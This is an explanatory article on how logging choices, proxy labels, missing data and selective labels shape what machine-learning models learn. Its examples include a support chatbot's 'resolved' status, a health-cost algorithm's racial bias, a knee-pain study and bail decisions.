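# How data capture and logging shape what AI systems learn, and the problem of unmeasured outcomes

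## What does a record of events leave out?

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to recorded examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay gives the model its files on past loans, and a company that wants an automatic support assistant gives it old conversations with customers. Once the system is running, the people responsible for it judge it mostly by the records it keeps of its own work.

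Data capture means turning events into data, and logging means storing them as they happen. Developers, accountants and form designers decided what the records would contain, often years before anyone thought of training a model. An unmeasured outcome is a result that matters to someone but is missing from the records, recorded for only some cases, or recorded too late to use. A model cannot learn directly from such an outcome, and its operators may not notice when the outcome gets worse.

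### From an event to a record

An online shop charges a customer twice for the same order. She asks for a refund in the chat window on the shop's website, and an automated assistant answers.

Whether any of this becomes data depends first on the instrumentation, meaning the sensors, forms or code that record events. The chat software stores her messages and the time of each, but not the twenty minutes she spent searching for the chat window or the call she makes to her bank afterwards. Another customer with the same double charge who never finds the window does not appear in the chat data.

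The format of a log, the stored record of events, also limits what it can include. A developer chooses its fields, such as a customer number, the text, start and end times, and a status. If the status field accepts only "resolved" and "passed to a person", even an employee who knows that the customer gave up cannot enter that as the status.

Small choices of format can harm people. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Universal Credit, the British welfare system. The software calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month window, which opened when the person filed the claim. If an employer paid someone £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window. The system then took the monthly wage to be £2,000 and cut the benefit, even though each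 payment in the record was correct.

Storage costs money and old conversations are a privacy risk, so the shop also samples and deletes. It might keep the full text of one conversation in ten for ninety days. If the bank takes four months to settle the dispute, the conversation will have been deleted before anyone can compare it with the outcome.

To train a better assistant, the shop needs a label, the recorded value that a model learns to predict. It already records each conversation's status, so it uses "resolved" as the label at no extra cost. The new model learns which replies tend to come before "resolved". Once the shop installs it, its replies shape next month's conversations, which become the next round of training data. If a curt reply made people leave, the log would record it as a success, and the next model would produce more curt replies.

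In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) draw the last, easily overlooked step of that loop as an arrow from the decision to both the true outcome and its recorded substitute. The decision can affect the two differently. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the medical costs on file while the patient's health improves. An analyst who treats high costs as a sign of poor health would conclude that the programme did harm.

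### Constructs, proxies and validity

Social scientists have a vocabulary for this, which Jacobs and Wallach brought to the study of computer systems. A construct is what someone wants to know or improve, such as health, and it often can't be observed directly. A proxy is a recorded quantity that people use in its place. For the shop, the construct is whether the customer's problem went away, and the proxy is the status "resolved".

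Even a plain physical quantity needs some care. Jacobs and Wallach write one measurement of a person's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ the error of the n-th measurement. If the errors average out to zero, as with a decent ruler, then the mean of many measurements approaches h. But suppose the heights come from dating websites. Men and women both overstate their height there, men more often and by more. The average of a million such reports settles on the wrong number, and the gap between the sexes comes out wrong as well. More data shrinks random error and leaves systematic error exactly where it was, which is why a very large log is no protection against a bad proxy.

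Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is a matter of degree, and divide it into seven aspects:

- face validity: do the values look plausible?
- content validity: do they cover the whole construct, and only that?
- convergent validity: do they agree with other measures that have already proved sound?
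- discriminant validity: do they move with something they should have little to do with?
- predictive validity: do they predict related facts that did not go into them?
- hypothesis validity: do they bear out what people already know about the construct?
- consequential validity: what happens in the world when people use them?

Income is a plausible proxy for social standing, but it leaves out wealth, so it misrepresents an artist with a fortune and hardly any earnings. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition counts false arrests and misses every crime that doesn't lead to an arrest. Checking COMPAS against another score built on arrests wouldn't reveal these errors, because both scores would share them.

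Validity is also separate from reliability, which means giving the same answer when the construct has not changed. A New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on one automated measure of teaching and 96 the year after, so the measure appears unreliable. The shop's status field, by contrast, is reliable. If the software processed the same conversation a hundred times, it would return "resolved" every time, whether or not the customer received her money.

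The standard way of testing a model does not catch this. Developers set aside some of the records, have the model predict their labels and count the errors, so the test measures agreement with the proxy. Guerdan and colleagues point out that no such test exists for the step from construct to proxy, because the construct is not in the data. They recommend a thought experiment known as the Oracle Test, which is to imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. The shop could forecast perfectly which chats will end up "resolved" and still know no more about refunds than before.

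### Three kinds of missing data

A record may include a field but leave it empty. Statisticians classify such gaps by cause, following Donald Rubin's 1976 work. Rubin defined "missing at random" there but did not yet use the term "missing completely at random", according to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013). In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2018) explain three kinds of missing data using a school survey that asks students their weight.

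A school that surveys its students about their weight can end up with three kinds of missing data. If a few students lose their questionnaires, the data are missing completely at random, and the sample is smaller but not biased. If rebellious older teenagers refuse to answer, and the school has everyone's age on file, the data are missing at random. This misleading name means that among students of the same age, whether they answer is unrelated to their weight. If obese students don't answer out of embarrassment, the data are missing not at random, because whether a student's weight is missing depends on the weight itself.

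Let R = 1 when the answer is missing, and let O stand for obesity and A for age. The probability P(R = 1 | O, A) equals P(R = 1) for the lost questionnaires and P(R = 1 | A) for the rebellious teenagers. For the embarrassed students, it depends on O even among students of the same age.

Weighting survey answers by age can correct the estimate when response rates depend only on age, but not when they depend on obesity itself. Suppose a school surveys 500 younger students, 10% of them obese, and 500 older students, 30% of them obese, so the true share is 20%. If 90% of the younger students and half of the older ones answer, 120 of the 700 answers come from obese students, or 17%. Weighting each age group by its real size brings the estimate back to 20%. If instead half of the obese students and 90% of the others answer, regardless of age, 100 of the 820 answers come from obese students, or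 12%, and weighting by age raises the estimate only to 12.5%.

An analyst who sees only ages and answers cannot tell which kind of school produced them. Mohan and Pearl derive tests that can rule out some explanations when several variables have gaps, but in a survey this simple, either explanation could produce any set of answers. The analyst has to rely on knowledge of why people don't answer. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, where they criticize the habit of assuming missingness at random because the software needs it. They also warn against the usual remedy of including every extra variable available. In a Stockholm health survey on changes in sexual identity, their results indicated that adding income to the correction weakened the estimated effects.

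### Four ways for an outcome to go unmeasured

All of that theory assumes the outcome has a named field in the record. Many outcomes never get one, and we can distinguish four situations that call for different remedies.

An outcome may never enter the record. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations in which people asked an AI assistant for help with a purchase. The assistant offered options or places to buy in 52 of them. Only 18 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase, and in none did the user report buying anything or dropping the idea. Tannenbaum notes that this is "not a measured 0% conversion rate", since all 67 purchases would have happened somewhere else. The sample is small and comes from a company that sells brands advice on their visibility in AI answers, and an AI did the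 labelling without a human check. These limitations don't weaken the narrower point that a chat transcript doesn't record a sale made elsewhere.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes constructs that nobody can observe directly, such as true criminal behaviour, from those an institution could pay to record, such as a patient's detailed health needs.

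An outcome may also exist for only some cases. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. Statisticians call these outcomes selective labels when an earlier decision determines which cases have them. People can also select themselves by answering or ignoring a survey.

A record can also leave out outcomes that take too long to appear. A county that adopts a risk score for defendants can count its jail population within weeks, but any effect on crime takes far longer to show. If the county revises the score every quarter, it bases those revisions on the jail numbers.

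Finally, people record some outcomes through a stand-in, such as arrests in place of crimes or, in a well-known case from American health care, past spending in place of medical need. Liu and colleagues think this happens because hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers and model builders use the bills they find, rather than because of carelessness. AI safety tests have the same problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found measures such as the refusal rate, the share of requests a model turns down, used as stand-ins for harm in the world. Only 72 came with a description of their blind spots.

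### Ten thousand conversations

In an invented example, the shop's assistant handles 10,000 conversations in a month. The software marks 8,000 of them "resolved" because the customer didn't ask for a person or write again. It would also mark a conversation "resolved" if the customer gave up and closed the window. Users rated 500 of the conversations.

Real companies use rules much like this one. *Autonomous Resolution*, a help page from Intercom, which sells a support assistant named Fin, distinguishes "hard" resolutions from "soft" ones. A hard resolution usually requires the customer to confirm that the issue is over, while the software records a soft one when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Intercom's team wrote in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025), a forum thread started by a customer, bosbeest, that it bills a conversation as resolved when the user gets an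 answer and does not ask for further help. A poster in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) understood that Intercom reverses the charge if the customer reopens the same conversation, but worried about customers who email or phone three days later instead.

An analyst can work out from the shop's log how many people wrote in and when, what they wrote about, how fast the assistant replied, how often they asked to talk to a person, and what the 500 raters thought, because the log has a field for each.

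The "resolved" count doesn't show how many problems the assistant solved. It solved 7,600 if one in twenty of the 8,000 people gave up, but only 6,000 if one in four did, and the status column would be identical either way. The analyst can't interpret a change in the count either. If "resolved" rose to 8,500 after an update, 500 more people might have got help, or 500 more might have lost patience. Making the figure a target would make it even harder to trust, an observation known as Goodhart's law.

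The 500 ratings came from customers who chose to leave them, so they may not represent customers as a whole. If the shop had picked 500 customers at random and all of them had answered, it would know the share of satisfied customers to within four or five percentage points. But a customer who has given up may leave without rating, or may stay to rate because she is furious. The ratings are therefore probably missing not at random, and the shop can't tell whether they overstate or understate satisfaction.

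Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, describes a log of 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Customers rated only 3,911 of them (5.55%), giving 2,755 fives and just 355 ratings of three or lower. Potteiger, whose employer sells text analysis, had a language model estimate each customer's satisfaction from the text. The estimates correlated better with the ratings than a reading of the customer's tone did (0.47 against 0.36), but they identified only 31% of the low ratings. For example, one customer complained in civil messages that the platform had taken a donation twice and that no refund had come. The model estimated a satisfaction of 4 out of 5, but the customer had given a 1. The estimates could be checked only against conversations that customers had rated, so their accuracy for the other 94% is unknown.

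The shop's payments system may have a better record of the double charge than the chat log does. If the shop issued the refund, the payments system recorded it under an order number, but the chat log has no field for that number.

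## How does the choice of label decide what a model learns?

An online shop could train its support assistant to predict whether a conversation was marked "resolved", whether the payments system issued a refund, or what rating the customer gave. The three assistants would behave differently even if they were trained on the same conversations, because training compares a model's output only with the label.

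The comparison works through a penalty. A developer chooses how much a wrong prediction costs, commonly the square of the error, and the software adjusts the model until the total penalty over the past records is as small as it can make it. With squared errors, the best prediction for a case is the average label among all cases with the same inputs. Write X for the inputs, Y for the construct and Y′ for the label, with Y and Y′ on the same scale. A perfectly trained model predicts E[Y′ | X], the expected label given the inputs, while its users want E[Y | X]. For a real model f, the difference splits into two parts:

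f(X) − E[Y | X] = (f(X) − E[Y′ | X]) + E[Y′ − Y | X]

The first part generally shrinks as developers collect more records and build better models. The second part is the average gap between the label and the construct. It does not depend on f, so more data and computing power do not change it.

A gap between the label and what it is meant to measure does little harm to a ranking if the gap is the same for everybody. A hospital that overestimates every patient's need by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Label bias is a gap that differs systematically between groups or situations, and it can change the ranking.

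Suppose a hospital serves two groups of patients with the same range of medical need. Each unit of need leads to $1,000 of spending in the first group but only $700 in the second, perhaps because patients in the second group live farther from a clinic or can't take time off work. The hospital offers extra nursing to anyone whose predicted spending reaches $8,000. If the predictions are exactly right, patients in the first group qualify at a need of 8 units, and patients in the second at about 11.4 (8,000/700). A second-group patient with a need of 11 therefore doesn't get extra nursing, even though a less sick patient in the first group, with a need of 8, does.

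Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) formalize this in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. Under their definition, a proxy is biased if two groups of people differ in their average true outcome even when the best possible model of the proxy, with group as an input, predicts the same value for them. The two groups of patients at $8,000 differ in this way. Fitting a separate model to each group, a common way to make predictions fairer, can therefore introduce unfairness with respect to the construct when the proxy is biased.

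### Medical spending as a label for medical need

Most later work on label bias starts from a real version of this example. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, tools like this score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

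The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its developers left race out of the inputs.

Outside researchers rarely see how such a product works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the label, as well as medical records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. Their main sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, observed over about 100,000 patient-years. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme anyone whose risk score was above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

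The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, across the range of scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score.

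The scores did, however, predict spending about correctly for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the software would have passed a test against its own label. The problem was that spending did not reflect illness equally in the two groups. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and distrust in dealings with doctors, though their data could not show how much each contributed.

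To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers ran a simulation. They took a White patient just above the cutoff and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

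The simulation behind that figure used each patient's actual conditions, which no model has in advance, so the figure does not show the effect of choosing a better label. In a second experiment, closer to the choice a developer faces, the researchers used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in their label. They then examined the roughly 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. Avoidable spending here means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

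| Label used in training | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and none did badly on the others. The choice of label made little difference to the usual measures of performance, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

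Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random among those with similar scores, a difference well within chance. Enrolling those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then kept the inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. A label that included health was likely to do better than cost alone because the measure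 counted illnesses, but the improvement was still strikingly large for a change to the label alone.

### Practice since 2019

The 84% comes from a test on the manufacturer's data. Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to build on it in a future version of the product, but that hope is not evidence that patients have benefited.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the largest American health insurers and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the study. The study did not name the product, but GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. In October 2019 New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the software didn't discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was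 "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do".

The reply was accurate, but the regulators had objected to the use of past spending to decide who needed care.

Two years later, part of the same team published *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), based on its work with dozens of insurers, hospitals, technology companies and regulators. The playbook separates two causes of bias. In the first, developers aim at the right target but miss it for some groups. For example, the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, performs poorly on Black patients. In the second, developers aim at the wrong target. The team found this far more common, although its evidence is consulting experience, not a survey. Because no automatic check reveals a wrong target, the team recommends writing down what an ideal algorithm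 would predict and comparing that with the variable the software actually predicts.

Researchers have continued to build better predictors of cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) covers 2.6 million people in six states who receive Medicaid, the public insurance for low-income Americans. The standard model underestimated the monthly costs of Black patients and overestimated those of White patients, with differences of $11 to $46. A newer method narrowed the differences to between $5 and $25. This makes the cost estimates fairer, but they don't measure whether those patients received the care they needed.

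A recent result from Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, shows that a more accurate cost model can place more Black patients in the lowest-cost group. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) compares a new model, Franklin, with the HCC model. Franklin explains 48% of the variation in Black beneficiaries' costs (on a logarithmic scale), against 14% for HCC. It places 15.8% of them in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, close to the 16.0% who belong there by actual cost, while HCC places 10.1%. Cost is a defensible target for risk adjustment, which exists to match payments to expected costs. But if a hospital used the same predictions to find sick people, more of its Black patients would start at the bottom of the list, and the cost data would not show which of them were healthy and which had gone without care.

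### When extra inputs make predictions worse

Giving a model every available input can fail, as the example of the hospital with two groups of patients shows. Developers usually do this because they expect the model to benefit from useful information and ignore the rest.

Suppose the hospital's model uses only each patient's current need as an input. It can't tell the groups apart, so it predicts $850 per unit of need for everyone, and the $8,000 cutoff falls at a need of 9.4 in both groups. Every predicted bill is wrong by $150 per unit of need, but the hospital admits exactly the sickest patients. If the developers add last year's spending, which reveals who belongs to the cheaper group, the model predicts the label, each patient's bill, exactly. But the cutoff then falls at a need of 8 in the costlier group and 11.4 in the cheaper one, so the hospital admits some patients ahead of others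 who are sicker.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. Let S = E[Y′ | X] be the simple prediction and C = E[Y′ | X, Z] the complex one, which also uses the extra inputs Z. They show that

E[(C − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] = (E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)]) − 2 E[Cov(C, Y | X)]

The left side is how much worse the complex model does on the construct. The bracket on the right measures how much Z improves prediction of the proxy, and it is never negative. The complex model does better on the construct only if the last term outweighs the bracket. The last term measures whether, among people with the same X, those with higher complex predictions also tend to have higher true outcomes. If they have lower ones on average, or if there is no relation, adding Z makes predictions of the construct worse whenever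 it changes them.

A simpler test applies to a single extra input if the complex prediction is linear in that input. Developers should leave the input out if, given the others, its average correlation with the construct is zero or has the opposite sign to its correlation with the proxy. Leaving it out can also be right when this condition isn't met. More inputs generally do help, as the conventional advice says, when the proxy differs from the construct only by independent random noise.

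In crime prediction, the same feature can be associated with a higher chance of arrest and a lower chance of offending. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhoods have little to do with criminal behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence is more likely to lead to an arrest where there are more police. He is therefore somewhat less likely to offend again, but the heavier policing makes him more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests will give him the higher score.

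It is harder to tell whether this describes a real city. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrest cases from an American county. Nobody had a record of who had actually reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving location out improved the predictions when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. Including location improved the predictions when they assumed a strong enough relation in the opposite direction. Developers can't tell from arrest data which assumption is right, so they have to argue from what they know about policing and crime.

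For health care, the researchers could check against a measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues had released a synthetic version of the hospital data to protect patients' privacy, and the researchers used it to train two models to predict cost. One model used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer inputs identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients. A developer who has to use a biased label can therefore sometimes reduce the damage by choosing inputs more carefully.

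Removing inputs helps only sometimes, and removing them at random could just as well make matters worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend obtaining the true outcome for a smaller set of people, where possible, and testing the choice of inputs on them.

### Asking patients about their knees

Obermeyer and Mullainathan, who co-wrote the 2019 study, also worked on a study of knee pain led by Emma Pierson (2021), in which the team replaced experts' judgements with patients' reports. According to slides on the website of the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body, this was unusual because every hospital's image server holds X-rays with radiologists' readings, while X-rays paired with patients' own accounts of their pain are much harder to find.

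Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress, makes the pain worse. Another is that radiologists grade the wrong features. Researchers developed the usual grading scale decades ago on White British populations. A model trained to reproduce the grades would also miss whatever the scale leaves out, and could not be used to distinguish between the explanations.

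Pierson's team instead trained a model to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone. Stress and isolation affect how much pain people report, but they don't show up in a knee X-ray, so the pain the model learns to predict should come mostly from the joint. To check that the model hadn't simply learned to recognise race from the images, the team tested it among patients of the same race, and it still predicted pain.

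Of the 4,172 people in the study, the team kept the images of 1,295 out of training and used them to test the model. Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Comparing only knees that radiologists had graded the same reduced this gap by 9%. Comparing only knees for which the model predicted the same pain reduced it by 43%, which is 4.7 times as much, though the margin of error on that ratio is wide (3.2 to 11.8). The model's predictions also accounted for more of the pain gaps by income and education than the radiologists' grades did.

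What the model learned also depended on which patients were in the training data. When the team removed all Black patients, the model explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for mixed training sets of the same size. Patients' reports helped most when they came from the patients whose pain the old scale had failed to explain.

If doctors used the model's severity measure instead of the grade to decide who might be eligible for knee replacement, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody in the study received surgery on that basis, so it is unknown whether those patients would benefit. The model's predictions explain only about 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the predictions depend on.

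### Labels that annotators make

Many datasets have no bill or pain score to use as a label, so developers pay people, called annotators, to examine each item and label it. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of "toxicity" in online comments, where each annotation is one person's measurement of how toxic a comment is.

An annotator's instructions determine what the label measures. Suppose a shop asks annotators whether its assistant "resolved" each conversation. In one conversation, the assistant tells a customer that her refund will arrive in ten days. If the instruction is "mark yes if the assistant answered the question", the label is yes. If it is "mark yes if the customer got her money back", the label is no or unknown. Annotators given the same instruction could agree with each other every time under either version, so the shop couldn't use their agreement to judge which instruction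 matched its purpose.

When annotators disagree, developers often keep the majority's answer. This works well when the disagreement comes from slips of attention. If each of three annotators independently gets a yes-or-no question right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time.

Disagreement can also reflect a real difference between people. Suppose 30% of readers find a comment threatening, perhaps because they belong to the group it refers to, and the other 70% don't. Three annotators picked at random will label it threatening by majority vote 22% of the time, and five will do so 16% of the time. With a hundred or more, the result will almost certainly be "not threatening". Hiring more annotators therefore makes the label more consistent, but also more likely to leave out the view of the 30%. If the developers store every vote and train on the share of annotators who found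 the comment threatening, the model can learn to predict that about 30% of readers would feel threatened. The developers can then choose what share is too high, instead of accepting the 50% threshold built into a majority vote.

Annotators also label the test data, so their mistakes distort the scores developers use to compare models. If 30 of 1,000 yes-or-no test items have the wrong label, a flawless model would score 97%. Random mistakes usually don't change how models rank, but the ranking can reverse if annotators make the same mistakes in the training data. Suppose model A is right about 950 of the 970 correctly labelled items and all 30 mislabelled ones. It scores 95.0%, although its true accuracy is 98.0%. Model B is right about only 945 of the 970, but it has learned to repeat the annotators' mistake on 20 of the 30. It scores 96.5% with a true accuracy of 95.5%, so the developers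 choose B. This matters more as models improve, because wrong labels account for a growing share of their apparent errors.

Labellers' prejudice is harder to study because researchers seldom know what an unprejudiced label would have been. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) got around this by adding the prejudice themselves. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. Then they raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points, and trained models on the altered scores.

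The models had no field for gender. They did have embeddings, long lists of numbers into which another model converts text, made from essays, letters, transcripts and résumés. From these numbers alone, a simple model could tell applications by men from those by women almost perfectly. To measure the resulting bias, the researchers rewrote each application to present the applicant as a man and as a woman, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predicted scores. Their formula for the average advantage of the male version comes to about

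−0.67 + 2b × 0.912

where 0.912 is how far the rewriting shifts the estimated probability that the applicant is male. At b = 2.5, the male version gains about 3.9 points. If the programme admitted the top fifth by predicted score, it would admit almost no women.

The −0.67 means that the model favoured the female version even with no added prejudice. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that was correlated with gender, so the model used gender cues as a proxy for it. A model with fuller information showed almost no such bias. A disparity in a model's predictions therefore does not prove that its labels were unfair.

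Their proposed remedy is to leave out inputs. Experts write hundreds of specific criteria about coursework, work experience and recommendation letters, a language model scores each application on them, and the admissions model sees only those scores. The researchers report smaller disparities and stronger cohorts as a result. In the experiment, though, the average prejudice applicants faced depended only on their gender. Real evaluators may mark down particular kinds of work or schools, and some of that prejudice could pass through the experts' criteria. Diagnoses raise the same worry. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) observes that a recorded diagnosis can reflect a clinician's judgement and resources as well as the patient's disease.

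### Is a cheap proxy good enough?

Developers have sensible reasons to predict cost. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs, available in many datasets and usable without cleaning. Sicker people cost more on average. Care management programmes also exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

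Correlation is the weakest of these arguments, because the correlation for a whole population can be high even when spending differs by 30% between groups with the same need. In the example of the two groups, suppose need is spread evenly from 0 to 20 in each. The correlation between need and spending is then 0.94, which most analysts would consider strong. Yet every first-group patient with a need between 8 and 11.4 gets the extra nursing, and every second-group patient in that range goes without.

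Wanting to save money isn't clearly a reason to predict total cost either. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management mainly prevents the crises that send people to hospital, while increasing spending on services such as primary care and help at home. A developer who wanted to save money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs, and the model trained on them did find more avoidable spending than the model trained on total cost.

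Availability is a better argument for using total costs as the label, but the alternatives were nearly as available. Avoidable costs come from the same insurance claims as total costs, and the manufacturer counted chronic conditions in its own national data once the researchers asked it to. The argument is stronger for knee pain, because somebody had to collect the patients' reports before anyone could train a model on them.

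Comparing labels may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applies a method called AEquity to the health-cost case. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available and split evenly between Black and White patients, was enough to identify the least biased of three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. AEquity can only choose among labels that have been recorded.

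Cost is a reasonable label when the user wants to know cost, as in setting a budget, and a tolerable one when its errors are unrelated to who the patient is. Checking for such a relationship requires another measure of health, and all such measures have gaps. Mhasawade and colleagues show that a second proxy can reveal a problem more easily than it can rule one out, because a noisy measure may miss a real difference. For instance, the count of chronic conditions includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count probably understates how sick they are, and the true gap at equal scores would be larger than the 26.3% that Obermeyer and colleagues measured. Someone who never sees a doctor looks healthy under all three labels because they have no diagnoses or bills.

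## What can be learned when recording depends on the outcome or on an earlier decision?

An earlier decision, or the outcome itself, often determines whether anyone records the outcome, as with patients who never see a doctor. Analysts can still learn from records with such gaps, but how much they can learn depends on what they are willing to assume about the missing cases.

Bail is the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only a defendant at home can fail to appear in court, so the outcomes are selective labels. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the recorded outcome as

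Y = D × Y*

Here D is 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not, and Y* is 1 if the defendant would fail to appear when released. Y is 0 for every jailed defendant, whatever Y* is. A zero can therefore mean either that the defendant was released and came to court or that the defendant was in jail and could not fail to appear. Lending, hiring, medical testing and tax audits have the same structure.

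Suppose a court hears 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 105 (15%) fail to appear. If it had released everyone, the rate would depend on how many of the 300 detained defendants would have appeared. It would be 10.5% (105 in 1,000) if all of them had and 40.5% (405 in 1,000) if none had. From the records alone, the true figure could be anywhere in that range. The range is 30 percentage points wide because the court detained 30% of the defendants, and it would be just as wide with a million cases in the same proportions.

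### What the judge saw

Analysts can narrow the range by filling in the missing outcomes from similar people, provided the outcomes are missing at random. If 15% of released defendants with a certain age, charge and record failed to appear, the analyst assumes the same rate for detained defendants who match them. The outcomes are missing at random if the judge used only what is in the file, but judges usually see more than the file contains.

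Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Sixty of them bring an employer or relative who promises to get them to court, but the court's software has no field for this. If released, 6 of these 60 would fail to appear, and so would 16 of the other 40. The judge releases the 60 and detains the 40, so the records show 6 failures among 60 people, or 10%. An analyst who applies that rate to everyone would expect 10 failures if the court released all 100, but there would be 22.

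Filling in the missing outcomes can also overstate the risk, if the judge detained people out of prejudice and they were in fact more reliable than the rest. The file doesn't show whether the judge was perceptive or prejudiced.

A model trained on released defendants has the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that such a model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk for people whom a judge chose to release, when the court wants P(Y = 1 | X), the risk for anyone with that file. Testing the model on records the developers set aside doesn't reveal the difference, because those outcomes also come only from released people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) makes the general point that the data for judging a new system come from the decision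 process the system is supposed to improve.

Lending adds another hidden choice, because an applicant the bank approves may still reject the terms. Rambachan and colleagues note that an analyst may understand the bank's decision well but have little idea why some applicants turn down the offer.

### Lenient and strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes using differences in leniency between judges to get around their private knowledge. The method is for courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Two judges in such a court see similar defendants, so the lenient judge releases some people whom the strict judge would have detained, and their outcomes can be observed.

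Suppose the strict judge described above releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of them fail to appear. A lenient colleague hears another 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 180 fail to appear. To test whether an algorithm would choose better than the strict judge, an analyst has it rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, then removes the 200 with the highest scores. This leaves 700 people, the same number the strict judge released. If 90 of the 200 she removed had failed to appear, 90 failures remain, compared with the strict judge's 105. She doesn't have to guess any missing outcomes, because everyone left on the list was actually released.

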